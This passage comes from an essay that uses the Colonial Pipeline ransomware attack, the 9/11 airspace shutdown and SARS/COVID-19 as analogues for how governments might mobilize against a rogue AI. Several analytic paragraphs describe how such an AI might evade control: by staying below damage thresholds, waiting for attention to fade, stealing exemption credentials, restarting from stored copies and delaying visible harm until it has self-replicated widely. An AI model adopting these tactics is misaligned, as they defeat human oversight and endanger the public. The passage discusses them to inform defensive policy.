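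President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity within days of the attack, but it was mainly about the federal government's own systems, and officials had probably been drafting it for some time. The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security as well as airports, issued binding rules for pipelines on 27 May, 20 days after the attack. The rules required owners of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents, appoint a coordinator available at all hours, and report gaps in their defences within 30 days (*DHS Announces New Cybersecurity Requirements for Critical Pipeline Owners and Operators*, 2021). A second TSA directive on 20 July required specific protections against ransomware and a recovery plan. These rules dealt with a free-rider problem. Colonial paid a ransom and lost a few days' income, but drivers and airlines bore much of the cost of the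 closure, so the company had too little reason to prepare.

The Justice Department moved at a similar pace. On 3 June the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, told all federal prosecutors to notify headquarters of every ransomware case and to file urgent reports on major attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure (Department of Justice, *Guidance Regarding Investigations and Cases Related to Ransomware and Digital Extortion*, 2021). An official told Reuters that ransomware investigations would get a similar priority to terrorism. In the same week an attack threatened the country's largest meat supplier, JBS, and the FBI director compared the challenge of ransomware to that of September 11.

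On 7 June, a month after the attack, the Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins. Investigators had followed the ransom through bitcoin's public ledger to an address for which the FBI held the private key, which works like a password. The announcement did not explain how the FBI had obtained the key. The seized coins made up 85 percent of the ransom, but they were worth only $2.3 million, about half of the dollar value paid, because the price of bitcoin had dropped. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), the tracing company Elliptic estimated that the affiliate's share was also 85 percent, so the seizure seems to have missed the share that went to DarkSide's developers.

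The mobilization delay was between two days and a month counting from the attack, or about five years counting from when gangs began to target organisations. The response was also faster because the task force that recovered the ransom had been set up that spring, before DarkSide attacked.

### Why this attack and not an earlier one

Axios' *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* (2023) reported that experts were still unsure, two years later, why this incident had changed so much. Severity alone is a poor explanation, because locking the computers of 250 healthcare facilities surely put more lives at risk than a petrol shortage. But a hospital attack mostly affects the people who need that hospital, while the fuel shortage inconvenienced drivers in many states at once and produced pictures that anyone could understand. Easterly and Fanning (2023), in *The Attack on Colonial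 Pipeline*, recall the "snaking lines of cars" and call the attack the moment the danger became a "kitchen table issue".

This suggests that the damage threshold depends on how many people notice the harm at once, as well as on how bad it is. But the officials who had been preparing to act on ransomware might have seized on any large attack that spring, and the JBS attack followed so soon that its effect on policy is hard to separate from Colonial's.

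Later ransomware victims did not all get the help that Colonial Pipeline got, and gangs that attacked small targets such as dental practices could still expect ordinary police work. In *DAG Monaco Delivers Remarks at Press Conference on Darkside Attack*, Monaco promised to "spare no effort" when ransomware hit critical infrastructure. But Analyst1's *The Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attack, One Year Later* points out that recovering a ransom takes resources that the government reserves for the most significant attacks.

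### DarkSide closes

DarkSide claimed to be apolitical and interested only in money, according to TechRadar's *DarkSide hacking group apparently shuts down following pipeline attack*. Other criminals soon decided that the group was bad for business. The Russian-language crime forum XSS banned ransomware groups on the evening of 13 May, according to Flashpoint's *DarkSide Ransomware Group Faces XSS Ban, Servers Seized* (2021). The Hacker News (2021) reported that two more forums, Exploit and RaidForums, also imposed bans, and that REvil, one of the largest gangs, placed new restrictions on its affiliates.

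A day after the XSS ban, and a week after the attack, DarkSide told its affiliates that it was closing "due to pressure from the US", as quoted in iTnews' *DarkSide ransomware crims quit as Colonial Pipeline attack backfires*. The gang said that someone had seized its servers and moved its money to an unknown account, and it promised affiliates the tools to unlock the files of victims who had not yet paid. In June it was still unclear which authority had taken the servers. We have only DarkSide's word that any did, and the gang would have had reason to invent the seizure if it wanted to keep its affiliates' earnings.

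The security company Intel 471 predicted that many of the retreating operators would resurface "under new names and updated ransomware variants", according to Krebs on Security's *DarkSide Ransomware Gang Quits After Servers, Bitcoin Stash Seized* (2021). Former operators of the GandCrab gang had already done this in 2019, when they created REvil. A member of REvil told an interviewer that American efforts would not affect the gang's work "in any way".

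### Counting ransoms since 2020

Nobody knows how much victims pay in total. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, identifies the digital wallets that gangs use and adds up the ransoms that arrive in them. It keeps finding more wallets, so its first total for a year tends to be too low and grows later. Koven (2022) told the Senate in mid-2022 that the company had identified $712 million in payments for 2021. SecurityWeek reported that the 2021 total had risen to $983 million by early 2024.

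The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) counts incidents using reports of suspicious activity from banks and other financial companies. The reports miss incidents that no company notices or reports, and include some payments that were only attempted. The table combines yearly incident counts from FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) with Chainalysis's estimates. The later estimates come mostly from CPO Magazine and The Hacker News (2025), but those for 2024 and 2025 come from Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026).

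| Year | Payments, earlier estimate | Payments, later estimate | Incidents, FinCEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $694 million | $905 million | not comparable |
| 2021 | $712 million | $983 million | 1,403 |
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million | 1,206 |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion | 1,512 |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | 1,476 |
| 2025 | $820 million | perhaps $900 million | not yet published |

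Ransom payments were higher in 2021 than in 2020, even though the mobilization began in May, and reports to FinCEN increased significantly in the second half of the year. Some of that increase may only reflect banks becoming more alert to ransomware, but the Atlantic Council, using other data, also found that activity had declined "slightly, if at all" in the year or so after Colonial. DarkSide disappeared within a week, but this had no visible effect on the yearly totals.

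The large fall came in 2022, when payments dropped by 42 percent and FinCEN's incident count by 14 percent. But payments more than doubled to a record in 2023. They then fell by more than a quarter in 2024 and have been roughly flat since, if we compare the first estimate for 2025 with the first estimate for 2024. A rival tracing company, TRM Labs, also found payments steady in 2025, at about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

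Attacks have not levelled off in the same way. The number of victims that gangs listed on their websites rose by 50 percent in 2025, the most active year on record. Some gangs reposted old victims or claimed those of other gangs, so the true rise may be smaller. Still, a single attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that year did about $2.5 billion of economic damage, roughly three times what all gangs collected in ransoms.

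### The war, the police and the victims who would not pay

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, nine months after the Colonial attack, and many of the largest gangs had members in the region. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments doubled to more than $1 billion in 2023*, some turned from extortion to espionage, and some victims feared that paying a Russian gang would break sanctions. TechTarget reports that many attackers stole data in 2022 without locking any files.

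The FBI also contributed to the fall by infiltrating a gang called Hive. This prevented more than $210 million in payments, according to Chainalysis figures in TechRadar's *Ransomware payments hit an unfortunate milestone in 2023*. That would be about half of the 2022 drop, but only if the victims would otherwise have paid that year.

Payments rebounded to a record in 2023, although the war continued and the American measures of 2021 were still in force. Chainalysis concluded that 2022 had been an aberration, according to Accounting Today's *Ransomware payments soared in 2023*. Either the gangs adapted to both pressures within about a year, or some of the effects were temporary from the start.

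Police operations are a more plausible cause of the fall in 2024. American authorities disrupted the gang ALPHV in December 2023 and, with British help, LockBit two months later. The two gangs had taken about 30 percent of the ransoms in FinCEN's data for 2022 to 2024. But the timing doesn't fit perfectly, because victims still paid $460 million in the first half of 2024, after both operations, and payments fell to about $354 million only in the second half. Attacks increased in that second half, so more victims must have been refusing to pay or paying less. The operations may have contributed to this after a delay, since victims have less reason to pay a new gang with no record of keeping its promises.

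Victims seem to be refusing to pay more often. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the share who paid as 78.9 percent in 2022, 72.2 percent in 2023 and 63.8 percent in 2024, and Chainalysis puts it at 28 percent in 2025. I trust the direction more than the numbers, because Rankiteo's *Chainalysis* reports that the share had already fallen to 29 percent by the end of 2023, far below Computing's figure for that year.

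The change is due partly to better backups and faster recovery, and partly to regulators who discourage payment. Victims' refusal to pay and government action therefore partly overlap as explanations.

The gangs also adapted after ALPHV and LockBit collapsed. Newcomers targeted small and medium-sized organisations, and by 2025 some analysts counted as many as 85 active groups. Police responded by going after the services the gangs share. In May 2025 Operation Endgame, which involved Europol, the FBI and several national forces, seized servers and disrupted software that many gangs used to break into networks. Chainalysis judges that such operations raised the criminals' costs without drastically reducing the number of attacks.

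### Opponents beyond the reach of arrest

A simple sum helps to explain why the gangs have lasted. Let $q$ be the chance that a victim pays, $R$ the ransom, $c$ the cost of the attack, $p$ the chance of arrest and $F$ what an arrest would cost the attacker. The expected profit is

$$qR - c - pF$$

Groups with probable links to Russia took 74 percent of ransomware revenue in 2021, and Russia generally ignores gangs that leave Russian targets alone. For members of these gangs, $p$ is close to zero, so even a very long prison sentence hardly changes the expected punishment. Biden raised the problem with Putin in Geneva on 16 June 2021, but the war in Ukraine later made Russian cooperation much less likely.

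American authorities could still lower $q$ and $R$ and raise $c$. By 2025 the average revenue per claimed victim had fallen by at least a third in a year. But the average price of access to a victim's network, one of the attackers' costs, also fell, from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Ransoms in 2025 came to 58 times what criminals paid the brokers who sell such access. Attackers have other expenses, but with that margin the business can stay profitable even if many attacks fail.

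A rogue AI cannot be arrested, so defenders would have to take its servers and money and frighten off its business partners, which apparently worked on DarkSide. It is unclear which of these measures made the gang close. Its members may also have worried that Russia would give them up, since Biden had said publicly that Washington was in direct contact with Moscow about the attackers. If that fear contributed, the gang's quick closure is weaker evidence that the same measures would work on an AI.

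Like Conficker's creators, DarkSide's members could quit, which a rogue AI trying to survive could not do. The later history of ransomware may be a better guide to a lineage of rogue AIs. Pressure on the largest gangs left a more scattered population, and the gangs most likely to survive are those that stay below the damage threshold.

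## September 11, 2001: an airspace closed in hours and emergency law that stayed

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, a terrorist network, hijacked four airliners in the eastern United States. They killed 2,977 people, according to IANS's *'Passage of time must never dim'* (2026). Al-Qaeda could not have destroyed the country, but intelligence officials feared that the next attack might involve chemical, biological or even nuclear weapons. The government therefore acted as if it were much closer to parity than it had reason to feel over Conficker or Colonial Pipeline. It closed the country's airspace within hours, and over the following weeks it gained new legal powers, most of which it still has.

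### Fifty-six minutes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States. In 2001 it had 22 regional centres that tracked high-altitude flights, and a Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, that oversaw traffic nationwide. The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a staff statement that draws on recordings, radar data and interviews, reconstructs what they knew that morning and when:

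- **8:24.** A hijacker's voice came over the radio from American Airlines Flight 11. The controller could not make out the words "we have some planes".
- **8:46.** Flight 11 hit the North Tower of the World Trade Center. A second airliner hit the South Tower at 9:03.
- **9:05.** Staff at the Boston centre had replayed the tape and confirmed that the hijacker said "planes", plural. Boston stopped departures in its region, and New York closed its airspace completely.
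- **9:25.** A manager at the Command Center asked FAA headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop, which would keep every plane from taking off. While the executives discussed it, the Command Center went ahead and ordered one.
- **9:42.** The Command Center learned from television news that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered all aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

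Nobody had given either order before. AINonline (2007), an aviation news site, credits the ground stop to more senior officials, transportation secretary Norman Mineta and FAA head Jane Garvey, who issued it at 9:26. The two accounts are compatible if senior officials approved what the Command Center had begun a minute earlier. The Commission's staff had the recordings, so their account is more reliable on who acted first.

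Counts of the aircraft in the air range from an early estimate of 4,300 to the 4,873 that Garvey reported to Congress. A later FAA statement gave 4,546. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), an archivist's account of the FAA's records, reports that the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m., about two and a half hours after Sliney's order. AINonline's timeline (2007) puts the last civilian landing at 2:07 p.m. All of these aircraft landed without incident.

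Two days later the FAA restarted the system "a little at a time", as its director of air traffic wrote to staff. According to FlightGlobal, airports could reopen once they met new security rules, and passenger flights temporarily could not carry mail or cargo. Boston's Logan Airport, where two of the hijacked flights had taken off, stayed closed longer.

The shutdown came too late to affect the attack, because all four hijacked planes had taken off by 8:42. It could only have prevented any further hijackings al-Qaeda had planned.

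### Landing every plane instead of finding four

The FAA could do this because air traffic control already worked by central command. AINonline's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001) describes 17,500 controllers acting under the direction of one centre. They were already talking to professional pilots who followed their instructions every day. The planes also had enough places to land, with only about ten aircraft in the air for each of the country's 460 airports with control towers, and more than 15,000 smaller airfields available. Time's *The Day the FAA Stopped the World* mentions two conditions that also helped, clear weather in the crowded northeast and the light traffic of a Tuesday after the summer holidays.

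The order was also fail-safe, meaning that it left the system in a harmless state. Every flight has to land within hours anyway, and a parked plane endangers nobody. Flights arriving across the Atlantic were a partial exception, because some lacked the fuel to turn back. Canada accepted them while closing its own airspace. AINonline counted 120 diverted flights, while *Closure of the North American Airspace, September 11, 2001* puts the number at about 235.

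Even this shutdown needed exemptions from the first day. The Command Center let medical, military and police flights take off if they supplied their route and the names and social security numbers of everyone on board. Each flight then transmitted a code that identified it to controllers. A shutdown of computer networks would need similar exemptions for hospitals and emergency services, and a rogue AI might steal the credentials that prove a machine is exempt.

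Unlike Sliney, the military had to know which planes the hijackers controlled, and its part of the response failed. On three of the four planes, the hijackers had turned off the transponder, which broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude. American Airlines Flight 77 flew towards Washington for 36 minutes without anyone noticing. FAA radar was tracking it throughout, but for the first eight minutes the software did not display the signal to the controllers responsible. After that, they missed it because they were searching to the west and the plane was flying east.

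At 9:21 the FAA told the air force that Flight 11 was on its way to Washington, more than half an hour after it had crashed in New York. Fighters took off from Virginia to intercept it. Permission to shoot down hijacked airliners reached the regional air defence command at 10:31, 28 minutes after the last of them had crashed in Pennsylvania. The 9/11 Commission's staff blamed the people less than the procedures, which were written for hijackings where the plane would be easy to identify and there would be time to pass requests up two chains of command.

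This contrast is probably the most useful part of the case for thinking about a hidden AI. Defenders who cannot tell which machines the AI occupies face the same problem as the air force, and may be tempted to shut them all down, as Sliney grounded all planes. But that might not be enough, because stored copies of an AI might restart when the power returns, whereas a landed plane needs a pilot to take off again.

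### Four measures and how long they took

President Bush declared a national emergency on 14 September under a 1976 law that let him do so with a signature. The proclamation expanded his authority to mobilize troops and the National Guard. About a week later he issued a companion order that let the Treasury and State Departments impose sanctions on people and groups they designated as terrorists.

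On the same day as the proclamation, Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), with one vote against. It is about sixty words long, according to El Espectador's *El legado del 11-S*, and permits force against anyone who carried out or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. The much longer USA PATRIOT Act, which gave investigators wider surveillance powers and easier access to records, took six weeks to pass. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), a merger of existing agencies, took more than a year to set up.

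| Measure | Time from attack to enactment | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency | 3 days | In force, renewed in September 2026 |
| AUMF | 3 days to pass, 7 days to signature | In force |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 45 days | Largely in force, though some surveillance powers lapsed in 2020 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 440 days | Operating, with much of its effort now on immigration |

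The fastest measures gave the president wide discretion in few words, and later presidents used it broadly. By the time the Islamic State group emerged, a decade after the attacks, the government was treating the AUMF as covering al-Qaeda's successors. Presidents have relied on it in Syria, Yemen and Somalia, and in 2025 President Trump invoked it for strikes in Nigeria, according to the Hindustan Times' *How counterterrorism has empowered Donald Trump's imperial presidency*. *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Dixon, 2026) argues that successive administrations have stretched it beyond any reasonable interpretation.

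Repeal might change less than Dixon hopes. Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, says the law has been the central authority for operations against terrorists for 25 years, but thinks it matters much less now because some of the threats have faded and the United States holds few detainees. Presidents have also developed theories that the Constitution itself lets them use force against terrorists, and Congress has approved the campaign by other means.

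The procedure for ending an emergency power seems to affect whether it ends. The national emergency lapses each September unless the president renews it, and every president has done so. The reason given in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025) is that "the terrorist threat continues". Congress is supposed to review such emergencies every six months, but Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* cites reports that found no evidence of proper reviews. Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official in the Bush years, wrote that nobody decided the sanctions framework should be permanent, but that letting it lapse was "unthinkable". The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted even longer. President Trump renewed it for another year in November 2026, according to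 the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026).

Powers that a president can renew with only a signature rarely end, but some surveillance powers expire unless Congress votes to keep them. Congress made most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary provisions permanent in 2006 but let others lapse in 2020. In June 2026 it also let Section 702, a later law that allows agencies to collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, lapse, although the surveillance can continue until early 2027.

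### Days, months and decades

When people say a disaster would "mobilize the state," they could mean for days, months or decades. The 2001 airspace shutdown lasted about two days, followed by a gradual reopening. The legal powers have lasted 25 years. Gallup's polls on the country's most important problem show that public attention peaked within weeks and faded over months. The figures come from Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010), Gillespie's *Terrorism Reaches Status of Korean and Vietnam Wars as Most Important Problem*, and GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026).

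| Poll | Americans naming terrorism as the top problem |
|---|---|
| 7–10 September 2001 | under 0.5% |
| October 2001 | 46% |
| November 2001 | 37% |
| September 2002 | 19% |
| September 2006 | 11% |
| August 2010 | 1% |
| August 2026 | under 1% |

Between October 2001 and September 2002, the share fell at a rate that would halve it about every nine months. Over the next four years it fell more slowly, with a halving time of about five years. The early drop slightly overstates how quickly people moved on, because more people mentioned fear of war or national security in November than in October.

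Americans remained concerned about terrorism long after it had stopped being foremost in their minds. In 2010, only 1 percent named terrorism unprompted, but 75 percent told Gallup that it was extremely or very important to their vote. Smeltz and Sullivan found in *21 Years After 9/11, Americans Are Less Concerned About Terrorism* that 58 percent still considered international terrorism a critical threat, down from nine in ten in 2002. This may help explain why the powers survived. Few voters cared enough to demand that Congress reopen them, but a politician who let them lapse just before an attack could expect to be blamed.

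After the attacks, many FAA staff worked 14 to 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for 45 days. The FAA's security staff then moved to a new agency, the Transportation Security Administration, whereas the volunteers who fought the Conficker worm had nobody to hand their work to after about three months of their most intense effort. Twenty years later, the TSA wrote the pipeline rules that followed the Colonial Pipeline attack.

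### The price and the defence

The wars that followed the attacks cost about $8 trillion, and the Hindustan Times puts the number of people killed at 900,000. Truthout cites a figure from Brown University's Costs of War project of roughly 4.5 million, which includes indirect deaths, such as those from disease.

The main civil-liberties complaint is that courts never ruled on whether the government's actions were legal. In the Los Angeles Times' *Legal legacy of 9/11 is a lack of accountability for the government* (2026), a lawyer describes what happened to a client, the German citizen Khaled El-Masri. Macedonian officers seized El-Masri in a case of mistaken identity, and the CIA flew him to a secret prison in Afghanistan and held him for months. An American court dismissed his lawsuit after the CIA's director said it would expose state secrets. Courts also dismissed suits over warrantless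 wiretapping and torture without deciding whether the government had broken the law. Fifteen of the 780 men held at Guantánamo Bay are still there.

Critics also object to new uses of these powers. The Trump administration has designated Latin American drug gangs as terrorist organisations, and its air strikes on boats suspected of smuggling have killed at least 277 people. In Minneapolis, federal agents used PATRIOT Act powers to obtain the financial records of labour unions and progressive groups without warrants.

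Defenders of the measures reply that the measures worked. Al-Qaeda has carried out one fatal attack inside the United States since 2001, which killed three people in 2019. The Hindustan Times counts 122 deaths in the country from sporadic terrorism, largely by self-radicalised jihadists. The FBI's joint terrorism task forces, which combine intelligence from federal and local agencies, grew from 35 to more than 200 and stopped many plots. In a 2026 YouGov poll, 48 percent of Americans thought the wars and surveillance had been worth it.

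The low death toll is good evidence that something worked, but not evidence of which measures did. Agencies could have shared intelligence without torturing anyone, and the value of the most sweeping surveillance powers is still disputed. The wars may have provoked more terrorism than they prevented. The defenders' case is strongest for the task forces and the early campaign against al-Qaeda, and weakest for the practices critics object to most.

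### What an AI incident would lack

A rogue AI could cause a visible disaster that kills many people, but the cause might not be visible. On September 11, some pilots first heard that a commuter plane had hit the North Tower. The second crash, 17 minutes later, made an accident very hard to believe. If an AI caused one blackout and then took no further visible action, investigators would have no second event to help them rule out an accident.

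A rogue-AI incident would almost certainly lack a known human enemy. According to FlightGlobal, investigators quickly identified most of the hijackers from passenger lists, passport records and car rental contracts. The AUMF then authorized force against "nations, organizations, or persons", and a rogue AI is none of these. El Espectador argues that war was already poorly suited to fighting al-Qaeda, which had no territory or capital to march on. It would be even less suited to fighting an AI lineage spread across rented servers, although a government could use force against people or states that sheltered the AI.

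The internet also has no equivalent of the FAA's Command Center. Defenders against the Conficker worm had to persuade more than 100 registries just to block some domain names, and RAND has studied whether anyone could shut down the whole network. Large cloud companies come closest to the FAA's position, since each can switch off its own machines, but none can give orders to the others. Shutting down computers would also do more harm than landing planes.

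The hijackers died in the attack and could not respond to the airspace closure, but a surviving AI lineage could wait for attention to fade. If it faded as it did after 2001, more than half of the people who had called the AI the country's top problem would no longer say so within a year. The new agencies and powers would probably still exist, but they might be used for something else. The Trump administration, for example, has reassigned thousands of DHS agents, including some from counterterrorism, to immigration enforcement.

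## SARS and COVID-19: mobilizing against something that copies itself

A virus multiplies, as a self-copying AI would, so each day of delay does more harm than the last. The September 11 attacks, by contrast, were limited to the four planes the hijackers had seized. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) infected about 8,100 people in 2002 and 2003, killed 774 of them and stopped spreading. COVID-19, which is caused by a related coronavirus, is still circulating. It has killed at least 20 million people and cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, according to the Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026).

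SARS was deadlier than COVID-19 for those who caught it. It killed nearly one in ten known patients, whereas *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimates that COVID-19 killed about one in a hundred people infected in England early in the first wave. The COVID-19 figure includes people who never saw a doctor, so the real gap is smaller than it looks. COVID-19 still did far more damage, largely because people could pass it on before they knew they had it.

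### Four months to notice, four months to contain

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, in southern China, on 16 November 2002. The Chinese health ministry reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) 87 days later, on 11 February 2003, according to a WHO chronology (2003). By then there were 305 cases and five deaths. Later that month an infected doctor from the region spent one night on the ninth floor of a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 other people. From there the disease reached hospitals in Hong Kong, Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto.

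WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003, when it knew of 55 cases. Three days later it issued a stronger one and named the disease SARS (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2003). Within a month there were about 3,000 cases in 20 countries. New cases peaked at more than 200 a day around the start of May, then fell quickly. On 5 July WHO announced that the outbreak was contained worldwide, 20 days after doctors in Taiwan had isolated the last known patient (CIDRAP News, *WHO says SARS is contained worldwide*, 2003). *The chronology of the 2002–2003 SARS mini pandemic* (Cherry, 2004) dates the last new probable case to 13 July, so the announcement may have been a few days early.

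The world took about as long to notice SARS as to stop it, with 116 days from the first case to the alert and 115 days from the alert to containment.

Health workers had no vaccine, no effective treatment and no quick test. They isolated patients, traced and quarantined their contacts, opened separate fever clinics and set aside whole hospitals for SARS. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) suggested that the thermometer may have been the most important tool. It also gave much of the credit to WHO's own alerts. Hospitals that received patients before the 12 March alert took no precautions and had the worst outbreaks, while nearly every place that imported its first cases afterwards had little or no further spread, Taiwan being the exception. WHO was assessing its own work, so its account deserves some caution, but such a sharp difference is hard to explain without the alerts.

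WHO also thought that airport screening had been effective, but *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003* found that checks on arriving travellers detected few cases and that checks on departing travellers did only slightly better. Most of the success seems to have come from finding sick people quickly and keeping them away from others.

### Why a thermometer was enough

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when this approach succeeds. Two quantities do most of the work in their model. The first, $R_0$, is the number of people whom one patient infects, on average, when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. The second, $\theta$, is the proportion of those infections that happen before the patient has symptoms, or without any symptoms ever appearing. If health workers isolate patients as soon as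 symptoms begin, with effectiveness $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, each patient infects on average

$$R_I = R_0\,[1 - \varepsilon(1 - \theta)]$$

The outbreak shrinks if $R_I$ is below 1. Even perfect isolation ($\varepsilon = 1$) cannot prevent infections before symptoms appear, so in that case the condition becomes $\theta < 1/R_0$. Isolating the visibly ill therefore works only if each of them infects, on average, fewer than one person while still feeling well.

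SARS met this condition easily. Fraser and colleagues put $R_0$ at 2 to 4 for Hong Kong and $\theta$ below 11 percent. The amount of virus in a patient's body peaked five to ten days after the illness began, so doctors had several days to act. With an $R_0$ of 3 and a $\theta$ of 10 percent, perfect isolation lowers $R_I$ to 0.3, and isolation that is only 75 percent effective lowers it to 0.975, just under 1. Contact tracing added a further margin. The model assumes that everyone mixes equally, which was far from true of SARS. In Singapore, five patients accounted for half of the 206 cases.

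For pandemic influenza, Fraser and colleagues estimated that 30 to 50 percent of infections happen before symptoms, and concluded that it would be much harder to control with the same measures. COVID-19 turned out to resemble influenza in this respect. Knock and colleagues estimate its $R_0$ in England at 2.8, which means that isolating people with symptoms would not have been enough to stop it if more than 36 percent of infections came from people without symptoms. Estimates of the actual share vary widely. *Outbreak investigation* reports that in a small Korean outbreak that began in a spa, 140 of the 192 contacts that investigators traced had met the patient before any symptoms appeared.

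The same arithmetic applies to a lineage of rogue AIs. Suppose that each copy would set up three more over its lifetime, and that defenders delete every copy as soon as it first does visible harm. The lineage shrinks only if less than a third of the copying happens before the harm. Unlike a virus, an AI could choose to postpone anything noticeable until it had copied itself many times, pushing $\theta$ towards 1. A government that waited for visible harm would then be too late, however fast it moved afterwards. It would need a way to recognise copies that had not done anything wrong yet, much as a laboratory test can detect an infection before the patient has a fever.

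Controls on the supply of advanced chips could also lower a lineage's $R_0$, perhaps below 1, even if defenders never found the existing copies.

### A fast alarm and slow lockdowns

International reporting was much faster for COVID-19 than for SARS. WHO learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in early January. WHO's expert committee split on 23 January over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency, and the agency declared one on 30 January. That was a month after WHO learned of the cluster, about a third of the time that passed before China reported SARS.

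By then China had already locked down Hubei, the province around Wuhan, on 23 and 24 January. Few other governments took such drastic measures in response to the declaration. Italy imposed Europe's first national lockdown on 9 March, 39 days after the declaration, when it had 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths. WHO called the outbreak a pandemic two days later. Ireland, Poland, Spain, Austria and others followed within a week, according to the dates in Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. England asked people to keep their distance from 17 March and made it compulsory from 24 March.

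Some countries acted after much less harm at home. India locked down on 24 March with 434 known cases, and South Africa three days later with 927. Their governments had watched hospitals in northern Italy fill up and were responding to that harm. The second country a threat reaches may therefore act after less damage than the first.

Officials who relied on case counts were using old information. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimate that newly infected people took at least nine days on average to reach hospital in most of the places they examined. From 13 March the UK told people with symptoms to stay at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital treatment. Confirmed cases then kept growing at the old rate for nine days and rose about eightfold, even though the first measures might already have begun to work. Governments in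 this position often added stronger measures before they could see the effects of earlier ones.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* blames a shortage of tests, poor surveillance and a "lack of urgency". By 13 March it was clear that infections were several times higher than officials had thought. Better measurement would have helped a great deal. In a simulation in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to two reduced total cases by 80 percent, with slightly milder restrictions on average.

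### What a week cost

If cases double every $d$ days, a delay of $t$ days multiplies them by $2^{t/d}$. Pellis and colleagues found that confirmed cases in European countries doubled about every three days before governments intervened. Early studies based on Chinese data had suggested six or seven days, and the difference matters more than it might seem:

| Doubling time | Cases after one week's delay | Cases after two weeks' delay |
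|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 2.2 times as many | 5 times as many |
| 3.6 days | 3.8 times as many | 14 times as many |
| 3 days | 5 times as many | 25 times as many |

A minister who believed the early estimates would have expected two weeks of hesitation to cost what one week really cost.

Arnold and colleagues used records for England to estimate what earlier action would have changed. They took laboratory-confirmed cases from 3 March to 1 June 2020, mostly hospital patients and health workers, and identified three periods. Cases first grew by 21 percent a day (the middle row of the table), then grew by about 6 percent a day under voluntary distancing, and finally shrank by about 4 percent a day under lockdown. The researchers simulated both turning points happening one or two weeks earlier, running each version 100,000 times. In the simulations, acting one week earlier cut cases by 74 percent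 and prevented about 34,000 deaths, while acting two weeks earlier cut cases by 93 percent. The lockdown could also have been much shorter, since starting a week earlier brought daily cases down to the 1 June level after 35 days instead of 69.

Most of this follows from the growth rate. At 21 percent a day, removing one week of growth leaves 26 percent of the cases, and removing two weeks leaves 7 percent. The calculation therefore depends on whether people would have responded the same way to the same rules a week earlier, when fewer knew anyone who was ill. Arnold and colleagues also caution that care homes had something like a separate epidemic, which a lockdown would have done less to control.

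Knock and colleagues reached a lower figure with a more detailed model. It represents age groups, hospitals, care homes and seven regions, and they fitted it to deaths, admissions, test results and antibody surveys. They estimate that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (plausible range 15,900 to 38,400), and that locking down a week later would have raised them to 132,800. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry adopted a similar number, about 23,000 fewer deaths, and concluded that the government should have acted a week sooner. It added that if advisory restrictions had come earlier still, England might not have needed a compulsory lockdown.

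Knock and colleagues estimate that extending the lockdown by two weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December, roughly a third as many as starting it one week earlier would have. But an earlier start could have made the second wave larger, because fewer people would have been immune in the autumn.

Speed may also matter more than compulsion. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* modelled the first 50 days of the epidemic in several countries. Spain, which imposed a closure, recorded 23,467 deaths in that time. The model estimates 3,487 deaths if Spain had closed down two weeks earlier, and 11,430, less than half the actual toll, if people had changed their own behaviour that early without any closure.

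### Billions of people and trillions of dollars

When governments did mobilize, their response was far larger than the one after September 11. The best record of their rules is the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, whose researchers coded each country's policies day by day. Its stringency index runs from 0 to 100 and combines measures such as school and workplace closures, bans on gatherings, stay-at-home orders and travel limits. The index doesn't measure enforcement, so a country that barely enforces a curfew can score as high as one that enforces it strictly.

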